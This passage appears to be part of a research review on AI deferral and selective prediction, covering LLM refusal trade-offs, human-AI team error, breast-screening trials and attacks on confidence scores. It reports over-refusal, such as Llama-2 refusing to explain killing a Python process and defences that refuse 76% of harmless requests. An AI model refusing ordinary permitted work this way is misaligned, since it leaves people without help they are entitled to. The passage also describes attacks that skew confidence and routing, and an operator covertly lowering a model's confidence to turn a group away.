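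|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair: refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled pair: safe-completion | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 | 90% | 56% |

Safe-completion scores better on both safety and helpfulness in both pairs, which is consistent with a shifted front. The controlled pair is the stronger evidence, since GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways. Failures were also milder. Among unsafe replies to prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's were of moderate or high harm, against 42.7% of o3's. On openly malicious prompts, though, much of the helpfulness gain arises because the scale rates a refusal with safety advice or alternatives above a bare one. The safe-completion model in the controlled pair also did slightly worse on safety in one category, malicious requests about illicit acts. OpenAI ran the study on its own models. *ALTSTEER* (2026) aims for a narrower change,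 making refusals more constructive without moving the refusal boundary.

### Whether the trade-off is real

Those who consider the trade-off real can point to defences that gain safety by refusing more. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) describes one that let only 5.5% of attacks succeed but refused 76% of harmless requests. *RefusalBench* (2025), which tests whether models decline questions that the supplied documents can't answer, draws the same conclusion. In its tests, GPT-4o wrongly refused 62.8% of the time and missed 4.3% of necessary refusals, while o4-mini wrongly refused 17.8% of the time and missed 21.5%. But those figures give a d′ of about 1.4 for GPT-4o and 1.7 for o4-mini, so the models differ mainly in their criterion for refusing, and o4-mini is also somewhat better at telling answerable questions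 from unanswerable ones.

The opposing view is that most of the apparent trade-off comes from models' poor discrimination between harmful and harmless requests. Llama-2, for example, gained no safety by refusing to explain how to kill a Python process, which is a routine way to stop a program. Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation (−0.032) between wrongful refusal and harmful compliance across their 21 models, and Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both. They conclude that the two failures are effectively independent. The correlation isn't enough to show this, because each model contributes only one point from its own trade-off front. If models differ widely in discriminability, the correlation across models can be zero even if each model must refuse more harmless requests to block more harmful ones. Noisy grading of harm also pushes the correlation towards zero.

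Sensitivity to wording is another sign of poor discrimination. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) proposes testing whether a paraphrase with the same intent flips a model from answering to refusing. Yuan and colleagues describe o3 working out the details of igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance, then refusing a blunter request for the same information. Better training can remove this inconsistency, and developers have evidently improved safety and usefulness at the same time.

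Training can't remove the overlap between harmless and harmful requests. A fireworks technician and a bomber may type the same sentence, and no model can tell them apart from the text alone. When answering the neutral version of the pyrotechnics request, GPT-5 withheld the figures and offered industry standards and a checklist for suppliers instead. This was safer than o3's answer but gave the technician less information. Partial answers reduce this loss, but the operator still has to decide how much detail to give strangers. An operator who can only change the system prompt or a threshold is in a harder position than a developer, because those controls mostly move a model along its existing safety–usefulness front.

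## Team errors when the hardest cases go to people

A referral prevents an error only if the person who receives the case gets it right. The cost rule assumed that people always do, and Chatrath and colleagues assumed that their clinicians succeed 90% of the time. With 39.2% of GPT-5.4's audits under review, each ten-point drop in the clinicians' success rate would lower the joint success rate by 3.9 points. The clinicians' true rate may well be below 90%, because the system sends people the cases that are hardest for it, and these are often hard for people too.

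Team risk is the error rate over all cases, counting the system's errors and those of the people it defers to. The definition is the same whether those people are radiologists, fraud analysts or programmers approving an AI agent's commands:

```
team risk = joint risk + (1 − coverage) × human error rate on deferred cases
```

Suppose a system working alone errs on 10% of all cases, and so do the people it defers to. At its chosen threshold, the system keeps 80% of cases and errs on 4% of those, for a joint risk of 3.2%. If an operator assumes that people also err on 10% of the deferred cases, the formula gives a team risk of 3.2% + 2% = 5.2%, about half the error rate of either the system or the people alone. But people's 10% average includes easy cases, so it underestimates their errors if the deferred cases are harder. If people get 30% of the deferred cases wrong, team risk is 9.2%. At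 40% it is 11.2%, which is worse than leaving everything to the system.

If the system handled all 100 cases, it would make 3.2 errors on the 80 it keeps and 6.8 on the 20 it defers, which is an error rate of 34% on the deferred cases. Deferral reduces errors only if people's error rate on those 20 is lower than that.

| People's error rate on deferred cases | Their error rate on the other 80% | Team risk | Error rate if people and system swapped cases |
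|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 5.2% | 14.8% |
| 30% | 5% | 9.2% | 10.8% |
| 40% | 2.5% | 11.2% | 8.8% |

In every row, people err on 10% of all cases. In the last row, they make fewer errors than the system on the cases it keeps and more on the cases it defers, so the threshold assigns both groups of cases to whichever side makes more errors on them.

The risk-coverage curve can't show any of this, because it uses only the system's answers and confidence scores. All three rows have the same curve, coverage and selective risk (4%). To see the difference, an operator has to plot team risk against coverage, which requires people's decisions on the deferred cases. Team risk equals the system's error rate at full coverage and the people's average error rate at zero coverage. Between those points, it can rise or fall.

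Human error also raises the cut-off for referring a case. If the person would get a case wrong with probability h, the system should refer it only when its own error probability exceeds D/C + h, rather than D/C, where D is the loss from a referral and C is the loss from an error. If an error is as bad as 20 referrals and people get such cases wrong 20% of the time, the cut-off rises from 5% to 25%.

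### Sending a case to whoever is likelier to be right

Since h varies from case to case, a single threshold on the system's confidence isn't enough. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that the lowest team risk comes from comparing two probabilities for each case:

```
defer if  P(person is right | case) ≥ P(system's best answer is right | case)
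```

In learning to defer, a system is trained to refer cases by comparing its own chance of being right with the person's. Suppose a system is 55% sure of one answer and 90% sure of another. With a threshold of 80%, it defers the first and keeps the second. If the person would be right 50% of the time on the first case and 99% on the second, the system should do the opposite. A fixed threshold gives the best result only if people are equally likely to err on every case. When referrals have a cost, the person's advantage has to exceed D/C, the cost of a referral divided by the cost of an error, so an operator still has to choose an operating point.

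Mozannar and Sontag's method needs training cases that have both a correct label and a record of what the person decided. They add one extra output, "defer", to an ordinary classifier and train it with this loss:

```
loss = −log P(correct label) − [1 if the person was right, else 0] · log P(defer)
```

Training raises the probability of the correct label on every case, and raises the probability of "defer" only on cases the person got right. When the system runs, it defers if "defer" has a higher probability than every label. With enough data and a flexible enough model, this leads to the rule above.

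Training the classifier and the deferral rule together can also let a simple classifier specialize. In Mozannar and Sontag's example, the data come from two groups, and the expert classifies the larger group perfectly. A simple classifier trained on everyone fits neither group well, while one trained to work alongside the expert can concentrate on the smaller group. But Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) prove in *Who Should Predict?* that even when a simple classifier and a simple deferral rule exist that together make no errors, no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find a pair much better than guessing, unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. They offer an exact method for moderately sized problems and a faster approximate one.

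In *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) use fraud detection to describe a practical drawback of specialization. A classifier that never learned the deferred cases can't advise the analysts who handle them, and it performs badly on those cases if the analysts are away. Leitão and colleagues suggest training the classifier on all cases first, then training the deferral rule.

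A deeper problem arises when people know things the system doesn't. A doctor who has treated a patient for years can beat any prediction based on the patient's records, which is much of the reason to defer to her, but the deferral rule uses only the records. Suppose she is right on 98% of one half of a group of cases and 60% of the other half, while the system is right on 80% of each and can't distinguish the halves. Her average is 79%, so the rule never defers and the team is right 80% of the time. Deferring to her on only the first half would raise that to 89%. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, prove that a deferral rule has to be calibrated finely enough to identify where each member of the team is better. They conclude that this becomes unattainable when people rely on information the system can't observe.

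### Limited reviewers

A clinic or a bank can't defer every case on which a person would do better, so Mozannar, Lang and colleagues cap the share of deferred cases. Under a cap, the cases to defer are those where a person would improve most on the system's decision, which may not be the ones where the system is least confident.

With several reviewers, the best person for one case may be needed more on another. Suppose Ann and Ben each have time for one case. Ann has a 95% chance of being right on case 1 and a 90% chance on case 2, while Ben's chances are 90% and 60%. Ann is better at both, but if she takes case 1 and Ben takes case 2, the expected number of right answers is 1.55. If they swap, it is 1.80.

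Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) automate this kind of assignment in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*. One model estimates the probability of fraud, and another estimates how likely each analyst is to judge a given case correctly. An optimization program then assigns cases in batches, within each analyst's limit for that day. In tests with teams of nine synthetic analysts, this reduced the cost of misclassification by 8.4% on average compared with other methods. The researchers used synthetic analysts because they found no large data set with decisions from several people on the same cases.

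The shortage of data also affects organizations that already defer cases. Leitão and colleagues point out that fraud analysts review perhaps 5% of purchases, chosen because the model was unsure, so the organization has no record of how its analysts would do on the other 95%. When an analyst blocks a purchase, the organization may also never learn whether it was fraudulent. Alves and colleagues reduce the need for data by requiring only one person's decision on each training case, but that doesn't supply the missing outcomes.

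### Drift and fatigue

A person's error rate also changes during a working day. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a workshop study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The radiologists correctly called 82.7% of normal scans normal in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. In a photo-labelling data set, Mou and colleagues also found nine people whose accuracy fell by more than ten points between the first and second halves of their sessions, although all nine had passed the attention checks.

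Their method makes the deferral rule depend on time. A network with a memory of earlier cases receives each new case and whether the person's last checked answer was right. It learns the person's usual pattern over a session and defers less when that person is likely to be tired. They tested it on sequences of 50 photographs, with simulated people whose accuracy followed the curves of three real annotators. Team accuracy rose from 90.4% to 93.7% for the annotator with the sharpest decline, and from 93.9% to 94.8% for the one with the smallest gain. When they replayed the annotators' actual answers, the gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though the last is too small to distinguish from chance with 200 answers per person.

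Removing the feedback on the person's recent answers lowered performance by at most 0.36 points, so most of the benefit came from learning when that person usually tires. An operator could also use this information to plan breaks. Feedback helped more when the simulated person departed from the usual pattern.

Mou and colleagues also tested the method on chest X-rays, with a simulated radiologist whose accuracy fell over each working day and recovered less towards the end of the week. The team's average AUROC rose from 0.792 to 0.837. The researchers had exaggerated the drift to make the methods easier to tell apart, so the size of that gain is weak evidence of what a real hospital would see. In all the simulations, the person's accuracy depended only on time, but real fatigue may reduce accuracy most on hard cases, which are the ones a system defers.

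When the rule estimates that a reviewer is tired, the system handles more cases alone, even though its own answers are no better than before. A threshold certified in the morning therefore no longer describes the system's behavior in the afternoon. Mou and colleagues acknowledge that this can reduce human oversight, and that an employer could misuse records of a person's errors to monitor that person. A system that rarely defers also can't detect that a reviewer has recovered, because it receives the reviewer's results only on deferred cases.

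### What reviewers learn about the deferral

All these methods estimate a person's accuracy from past decisions. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested whether people's accuracy also depends on what the system tells them when it defers.

Bondi and colleagues used photographs from Snapshot Serengeti, a project with motion-triggered cameras in Tanzania. The task was to say whether a photograph contained an animal. About seven in ten contain none, because wind or heat set off the camera, and distant or camouflaged animals make some photographs very hard. A group of AI models scored each photograph, and the system deferred those with scores in a middle range to people. The researchers chose this range to maximize team accuracy, estimated from volunteers' past labels, at a deferral rate of 1%. They picked 1% because it would leave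 people about 1,000 photographs a month to check, or three hours' work, and the estimated accuracy was still better than that of people or the AI alone.

On about 150,000 test photographs, the AI was right on 97.8% of those it kept and 57.7% of the 1,297 it deferred. Bondi and colleagues selected 80 deferred photographs, half with an animal and half without, so that the AI was right on exactly half of each kind. They recruited 198 people online, showed them worked examples and ten practice photographs, and asked each of them to judge all 80, with 20 under each of four conditions. The conditions differed in whether they mentioned the deferral and whether they gave the AI's prediction. The researchers did not tell anyone that the AI had deferred all 80.

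| What people were told | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the AI | 58.4% |
| That the AI had deferred | 61.9% |
| The AI's prediction | about 56.5% |
| Both | about 59% |

(The paper reports the first two figures directly. The last two follow from the averages it gives for pairs of conditions.)

People did best when told that the AI had deferred but not what it had predicted. Across all conditions, mentioning the deferral raised accuracy from 57.4% to 60.4%, and giving the prediction lowered it from 60.2% to 57.8%. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people concentrate harder when they know a photograph is difficult, but the study didn't measure time or effort.

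The evidence is better on why the prediction did harm. On photographs the AI judged wrongly, people told only its prediction were right 41.9% of the time, compared with 50.6% in the other conditions. On photographs the AI judged correctly, the prediction raised people's accuracy by 5.1 points. People already tended to agree with the AI when it was right, so a correct prediction could not help as much as a wrong one could mislead. The prediction also influenced people more when they were unsure of their own answer.

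If those two effects held elsewhere, showing people the AI's prediction would improve their accuracy once the AI was right on more than about 63% of the deferred cases. The AI was right on 57.7% of all deferred photographs. At that rate, showing its prediction would lower people's accuracy by less than one percentage point, compared with nearly two in the experiment's sample, where half the predictions were right.

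The experiment also supports the worry about shared errors. When people didn't see the AI's prediction, they were right on 66.3% of the photographs that the AI had judged correctly and on 50.5% of those it had judged wrongly. The volunteers who labelled the original photographs were right about 97% of the time overall, so their average would have greatly overstated the participants' accuracy.

The benefit to the whole system was tiny, though, because it deferred so few photographs. Raising accuracy on the 1,297 deferred photographs from 58.4% to 61.9% prevents about 45 of some 3,800 errors. At a deferral rate of 20%, the same improvement would reduce team risk by 0.7 percentage points. Bondi and colleagues don't expect the specific results to hold for other data sets or for people with more expertise. Two specialists who took the same test also did better when told of the deferral, but the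 effects of the two messages combined slightly differently.

### Evidence from breast screening

Breast screening offers the largest body of clinical evidence, because many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram and are short of radiologists. Early studies of referral used old scans. Health Imaging describes one from 2022 by Christian Leibig and colleagues, some of whom worked for Vara, which sells screening software. Their system referred an exam to a radiologist whenever it was too uncertain to rule out a suspicious finding. They compared this approach with the AI alone and with radiologists alone on records of 1,193,197 mammography studies. In 2023, Krishnamurthy Dvijotham, who also worked on the wildlife experiment, published another retrospective study with colleagues. They used past cases to find the range of scores in which clinicians had done better than the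 AI, and referred cases in that range.

Such studies can easily test many thresholds, but the radiologists in the records didn't know that an AI had passed them a difficult scan. The wildlife experiment suggests that knowing this can change people's accuracy. A trial can measure what radiologists do when they know that a scan came to them this way.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the main results of MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, a risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each scan, and the software marked suspicious areas for them. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers missed by screening and diagnosed before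 the next round or within two years of the last screening.

| Outcome | AI-supported | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found by screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is below the trial's preset limit of 1.20, so AI-supported screening met the trial's standard, but the result doesn't show that it reduces interval cancers. The higher share of cancers found by screening was statistically significant.

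The review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that the trial's threshold sent about 90% of exams to a single reader. That choice largely determines the saving in work. If 90% of exams have one reading and 10% have two, the average is 1.1 readings instead of 2, a 45% reduction, close to the reported 44%. Another review, *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, does not average such savings across studies because the operator sets them by choosing the threshold.

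MASAI is good evidence for giving harder scans more human attention, but it didn't test a system that acts alone. At least one radiologist read every scan, so coverage in the sense used here was zero. The trial also can't separate the effect of assigning readers by risk from the effect of marking suspicious areas. The marks show radiologists the AI's view, and showing people the AI's view did harm in the wildlife experiment. Trained radiologists who see a marked location may use that information better than online participants who saw only a yes or no.

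The Spanish AITIC trial came closer to actual deferral. According to the Institut national du cancer in France, the trial screened 31,301 women between 2022 and 2024, and the AI declared low-risk exams normal without a radiologist. Under the rule in the registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs (AITIC)*, people read only exams with a risk score above 7, which was meant to cut the workload by more than half. The trial wasn't randomized, but each woman's scan also went through standard double reading, so researchers can count the cancers that radiologists found among exams the AI would have cleared alone.

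The choice of threshold also explains much of the variation between studies. The meta-analysis *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* covers more than a million exams and finds almost the same cancer detection rate with AI as with two readers (a ratio of 1.01). In triage studies, differences in detection were small and mostly depended on each study's threshold. MASAI was the exception, with 20% more cancers found. The paper attributes this to how MASAI assigned readers, which was designed to preserve sensitivity.

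A larger British trial began recruiting in November 2026. According to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*, it will include nearly 700,000 women over three years and test whether most scans can be reviewed by one specialist instead of two. A specialist will still see every scan, so this trial won't test AI acting alone either.

### Whether deferral delivers

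Supporters of deferral can point out that in MASAI the AI-supported group did at least as well on every main measure with far less work. The trial counted results for all women in both groups, regardless of who read their scans. The wildlife experiment suggests that a change as small as one sentence on the screen can help reviewers. On this view, deferral works if an organization designs the system and the reviewers' work together and measures their joint results.

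Sceptics can answer that hardly any studies measure real people and AI systems working together. Alves and colleagues used synthetic analysts, most of the results of Mou and colleagues come from simulated people, and retrospective studies reuse decisions that people made under different conditions. Nalisnick and colleagues cite a user study in which a better AI model made the team perform worse. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues note that people given a second opinion by AI rely on it too much when it is wrong, and that the pair rarely does better than the better of the two alone. They see this as a reason to let either the person or the system decide each case, but that doesn't prevent errors on cases that both would get wrong.

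The sceptics are right to doubt any benefit calculated from people's average accuracy, as the 5.2% in the opening example was. MASAI shows that a well-designed arrangement can work, but people still read every case in it. It is therefore much stronger evidence for reducing second readings than for leaving cases to the system.

An operator can settle the question for one system by testing the team directly. For each calibration case, the loss is the system's error if it keeps the case and the person's error if it defers. The binomial test described earlier applies to team risk as it does to joint risk. To certify a 10% limit with 1,000 cases at δ = 10%, the team can make at most 87 errors. Comparing several thresholds requires a person's decision on every case that any of them would defer. Because team risk can rise as well as fall with coverage, the basic version of conformal risk control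 doesn't apply, but fixed-sequence testing does. The reviewers should work as they will in practice, with the same messages, workload and hours. Sending them some cases that the system would have kept, without saying which, would show whether the threshold is giving the system and the reviewers the wrong cases, as in the last row of the opening table.

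## Adversarial inputs that produce confident errors

A risk-coverage curve and the certificates built on it hold only if future cases resemble the calibration set. An adversary deliberately breaks that resemblance by choosing or altering inputs, based on how the system scores them, to get a particular result. More calibration data doesn't help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the risk when there is no adversary.

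Suppose a system gets 1,000 of 10,000 cases wrong. It accepts the 8,000 cases with the highest confidence, and 160 of those are wrong. Without changing any answers, an adversary then raises the confidence of 200 wrong answers that the system would have deferred and lowers the confidence of 200 right answers that it would have accepted.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over all cases | 90% | 90% |
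| Coverage | 80% | 80% |
| Joint risk | 1.6% | 3.6% |
| Selective risk | 2% | 4.5% |

The reviewers would see the system's answers on deferred cases improve, from 58% right to 68%, while the errors it accepted more than doubled.

An adversary can also submit their own cases. If selective risk is normally 2% and the adversary's confident errors make up 3.1% of the accepted cases, selective risk rises to 5%.

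### Ruined ranking, unchanged accuracy

Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, showed this effect on image classifiers by slightly altering the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs. The networks became more confident in their wrong answers and less confident in their right ones, but the answers did not change. The table covers attackers who could see a network's answers but not its internal workings. In the two attack columns, no pixel changes by more than 0.5% and 5% of its range, respectively.

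| Network | Source of the confidence score | Original AURC | Changes up to 0.5% | Changes up to 5% | AURC with random confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Probability of the chosen label | 0.07 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| DenseNet161 | Probability of the chosen label | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| EfficientNetB0 | Probability of the chosen label | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Five ResNet50 networks | Average of their probabilities | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
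| MobileNetV2 | 30 runs with random parts switched off | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| VGG16 | 30 runs with random parts switched off | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.27 |

Accuracy stayed the same in the first four rows and changed by less than 0.2 points in the last two. The last column is each network's error rate, which is the AURC that random confidence scores would give. If the AURC is above that error rate, the operator would have done better to accept cases at random.

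Attackers with full knowledge of a network did more damage with smaller changes. Using pixel changes of at most 0.5%, they raised EfficientNetB0's AURC to 0.553. The worst possible AURC at its accuracy is 0.558, which would require the network to be more confident in every mistake than in every correct answer.

Galil and El-Yaniv also attacked SelectiveNet, a network with a separate output that learns in training which cases to accept. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, one version accepted 64.8% of cases and got 0.12% of those wrong, so the accepted cases included about 8 of its 517 mistakes. Under attack, it got 8.0% of accepted cases wrong at the same coverage, so they included nearly all 517.

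These networks are old, and the experiments cover only image classification. The attacker also has to know the right answers or estimate them well, which is hard at scale. Larger ensembles resisted the attack better, but adversarial training, which trains a network on altered inputs, gave little protection.

### Why an accuracy dashboard misses it

Galil and El-Yaniv give the example of a lender that grants loans only to the applicants its model is most confident will repay. Someone who wants the lender to fail could attack the model's confidence scores to get loans approved for people who will default. This attack leaves every answer unchanged, so a dashboard that tracks accuracy would not show the drop that an ordinary attack causes. Galil and El-Yaniv add that services that screen inputs for tampering may also miss it, because it needs smaller changes to the input than an attack that flips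 an answer.

The operator has to track the error rate among accepted cases separately. In the example with 10,000 cases, suppose the operator checks 300 accepted cases a month and investigates whenever 11 or more are wrong. That rule would give a false alarm in about 4% of normal months and catch the attack in about 80% of the months when it occurs. But the operator has to learn the right answers promptly, and a lender may wait years to find out whether a borrower defaults.

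### The adversarial risk-coverage curve

A test under attack needs a stated set of allowed changes, because an adversary who can replace the whole input can produce any result. For images, researchers usually allow every version in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a limit ε, often 8 of the 255 brightness levels. The tester searches that set for the most harmful version of each test case and then ranks the altered cases by confidence:

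```
adversarial coverage(τ)       = share of altered cases with score ≥ τ
adversarial selective risk(τ) = error rate among those cases
```

An adversarial risk-coverage curve plots risk under attack against coverage at every threshold. Testers can only try known attacks. If their search is weak, the curve understates the risk, and a better attack may later reveal a higher one.

A system that defers to reviewers can fail on altered inputs in two ways. It can accept a wrong answer, or it can defer needlessly when the change is harmless and the right answer is still easy to find. An adversary can also exploit the second failure by causing enough needless deferrals to use up the reviewers' time.

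An attacker can also alter inputs so that cases go to the wrong reviewer. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2025) studies systems that route each case to one of several models or people. It describes attacks that send cases to a worse decision-maker, or to a particular one, such as a specialist who earns a fee per case and shares it with the attacker. The proposed defence trains the router on the most damaging input changes the attacker is allowed to make.

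### Grading rejections by the size of the change

Earlier tests of robust rejection did not penalize a model for rejecting an altered input. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) shows that this can be misleading. A method called CCAT rejected only 1.8% of unaltered handwritten digits and scored 75.5% on the usual measure of robustness. But an attacker could have made it reject 99.3% of the digits with changes of at most 0.02, when the test allowed changes up to 0.4.

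Chen and colleagues set a price for rejection that depends on the size r of the change. Rejecting an unaltered case costs as much as an error, and the price never rises as the change grows. They use two kinds of price:

```
step price:  1 if r ≤ α₀ε, otherwise 0
ramp price:  (1 − r/ε)^t
```

With a ramp and t = 2, rejecting an input changed by half the limit counts as a quarter of an error. The total robust loss is the average, over all cases, of the worst loss an adversary can cause through either a wrong answer or a rejection.

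Since operators will disagree about how heavily to penalize rejections, Chen and colleagues also propose a curve that doesn't depend on the penalty. For each fraction α from 0 to 1, the curve gives the share of cases where the adversary can get a wrong answer accepted with a change up to ε, or a rejection with a change up to αε. They prove that the total loss can be calculated from this curve for any penalty that falls smoothly from 1 to 0 as the change grows from 0 to ε. If the penalty falls in a straight line, the total loss is the average height of the curve. A tester can therefore publish one curve and let each operator apply its own penalty.

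One defence rejects an input if a small further change would alter the network's answer. Suppose every original input lies at least ¾ε from the boundary where the answer changes, and the system rejects anything within ¼ε of that boundary. A change of up to ½ε leaves the input outside the rejection zone, so the system still answers correctly. A change of up to ε can carry the input at most ¼ε past the boundary, which is still inside the zone, so the system rejects it instead of answering wrongly.

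The next table gives the total robust loss on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that also rewards a network for giving similar answers to the original and altered images. The last column shows the loss when the changes to an image can be twice as large as in training.

| Method | Only rejecting unaltered images costs anything | Rejecting changes up to 5% of the limit also costs 1 | The same price, with the limit doubled |
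|---|---|---|---|
| CCAT | 72.3% | 100% | 100% |
| TRADES with a confidence threshold | 50.0% | 50.0% | 84.9% |
| TRADES with the new rejection rule | 42.9% | 42.9% | 78.1% |

The new rule is better than the alternatives, but an adversary can still cause a loss on 43% of the images, and on 78% if the changes can be twice as large. Even without an attack, the rule rejects about 5% of the images that the network classifies correctly, because Chen and colleagues set every method's threshold to that rate. On handwritten digits with the ramp penalty and t = 2, the new rule did worse than a plain confidence threshold (a loss of 13.0% against 7.5%), because it rejects many large changes and the ramp still penalizes some of those rejections. The best defence therefore depends on how much harm a needless deferral does.

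### Evidential adversarial training

A system can get more answers right under attack and still become worse at identifying its mistakes. In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) tested six existing adversarial training methods in systems that can defer, and found that gains in accuracy under attack did not reliably improve the ranking of correct answers above mistakes.

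Evidential adversarial training (EV-AT) has the network report an amount of evidence for each possible answer. Adding 1 to each amount and dividing by the new total gives the probabilities, and the system defers when these are too evenly spread. During training, the method searches for the input change that moves the evidence most and penalizes the network for that movement, measured as the change in log(evidence + 1) for each answer. If none of these logarithms changes by more than ρ, no probability can change by more than a factor of e^(2ρ), or about 11% for ρ = 0.05. Keeping the movements small therefore limits how far an attacker can raise confidence in a wrong answer, but the training only encourages small movements and does not guarantee them.

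The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with one large network and basic image augmentation. Among the existing methods compared, IKL-AT has the highest accuracy under attack. The last column gives the AUGRC for a perfect ranking, calculated with the earlier formula.

| Training method | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy under attack | AUGRC under attack | AUGRC with perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
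| Standard adversarial training | 85.1% | 51.6% | 12.3% | 11.7% |
| TRADES | 84.5% | 52.9% | 12.8% | 11.1% |
| IKL-AT | 85.0% | 56.2% | 11.3% | 9.6% |
| EV-AT | 88.2% | 55.4% | 10.7% | 10.0% |

TRADES is more accurate under attack than standard adversarial training, but its AUGRC is worse because it ranks its mistakes less well. EV-AT ranks its mistakes about as well as standard adversarial training, so its advantage over that method comes from accuracy. EV-AT is slightly less accurate under attack than IKL-AT but ranks its mistakes better.

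Robust selective risk is still high. With a different augmentation, three of the strongest existing methods could cover only 26%, 23% and 18% of attacked images at a 5% risk limit, although a perfect ranking would have allowed more than half. Sournac and colleagues report substantially higher coverage for EV-AT. Their main test, AutoAttack, is a standard set of attacks designed mainly to change answers, so an adversary who targeted confidence directly might do more damage.

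Making a network robust also lowers its accuracy on ordinary images. EV-AT's 88.2% is the highest in the table, but the undefended ResNet18 in Galil and El-Yaniv's tests got 94.8% on the same data set. The networks differ, so the comparison is rough, but an operator who expects few attacks may reasonably find the gap too large.

### When the operator lowers confidence on purpose

The operator can also be the adversary. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi et al., 2025) describes a lender that wants to turn away a certain group without openly refusing them. The lender makes its model less confident about those applicants, so the system defers them as "uncertain", and many give up when faced with a long review or extra demands. Regulators see few refusals, and an accuracy audit finds nothing because the model still gives the right answer about these applicants.

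The researchers trained models to behave this way and measured the effect:

| Task | Group with lowered confidence | Share of the data | Overall accuracy, before and after | Accuracy minus stated confidence, in the affected range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting age from a face | White men | 22.9% | 56.9%, 57.0% | 33 points |
| Predicting income | Married people in professional jobs | 8.4% | 85.0%, 84.9% | 9 points |
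| Predicting loan repayment | Under 35, low credit score, home-improvement loan | 2.2% | 91.7%, 91.8% | 11 points |

The last column is what gives the operator away. A system that says it is 60% sure and is right 71% of the time in that range is underconfident, and an auditor can measure this. But lenders won't hand over their models, and they could report false confidence values. Rabanser and colleagues therefore propose an audit based on a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for showing that a hidden calculation was correct without revealing it:

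1. The operator commits to one model, so it can't swap in another during the audit.
2. The auditor supplies labelled reference cases, and the operator proves that the committed model produced the reported answers and confidence scores.
3. The operator sorts the cases into confidence ranges and proves that, in each range, the gap between accuracy and average confidence is below a public limit.
4. The auditor learns only whether the model passed.

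On a laptop, the loan model took 0.42 seconds per reference case, so 1,000 cases take about seven minutes. The face model needed an estimated 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes of communication per case, so 1,000 cases would take nearly four days.

The audit works only if the reference cases include the people whose confidence the operator lowered. Removing more of that group from the reference data made the manipulation much harder to detect. A failed audit doesn't prove bad intent, since ordinary training often leaves models miscalibrated. Rabanser and colleagues treat a failure as a reason to investigate. Rabanser also notes in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) that calibration alone cannot fix ranking errors, so passing the audit doesn't show that the model ranks its answers well.

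The reported results also suggest that a careful operator might be harder to detect. In a test on photographs, the researchers lowered confidence only for willow trees, which were 1% of the images. The overall calibration error rose from 6.6% to 18.2%, but changing 1% of cases can account for at most two percentage points of that rise. The rest must have come from side effects on other images, which an operator could try to avoid. Checking calibration within each confidence range is therefore more important than checking the overall figure. An auditor should also compare deferral rates between groups and check how often the model was right about the people it deferred. In the loan data, its predictions were correct for 94% of the targeted applicants.

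### Worst-case certificates or a cap on harm

One way to handle adversarial inputs is to certify a worst-case risk-coverage curve and accept lower coverage. Each calibration case has a loss of 1 if any allowed change would get a wrong answer accepted, and 0 otherwise. This loss depends only on the original case, so the binomial test works for joint risk even if the adversary knows the threshold. The worst change is hard to find, and known attacks may miss it, so a certificate needs a proof, for each calibration case with a loss of 0, that no allowed change succeeds.

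A simpler step is to choose the setting using attacked data. In simulations without deferral, *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) found that this reduced errors under attack and only modestly increased errors on unattacked data.

Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, prove that the loss of coverage is unavoidable for a fixed two-class classifier. If needless deferrals count as errors, deferring on a wider range of inputs lowers the classifier's error under attack but raises its error on ordinary inputs, because the added deferrals replace some correct answers as well as preventing some successful attacks. A better classifier can reduce both errors. *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (2026) adds that a limit on risk means little without a guarantee on how often the system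 acts, since a system that always defers would meet the limit.

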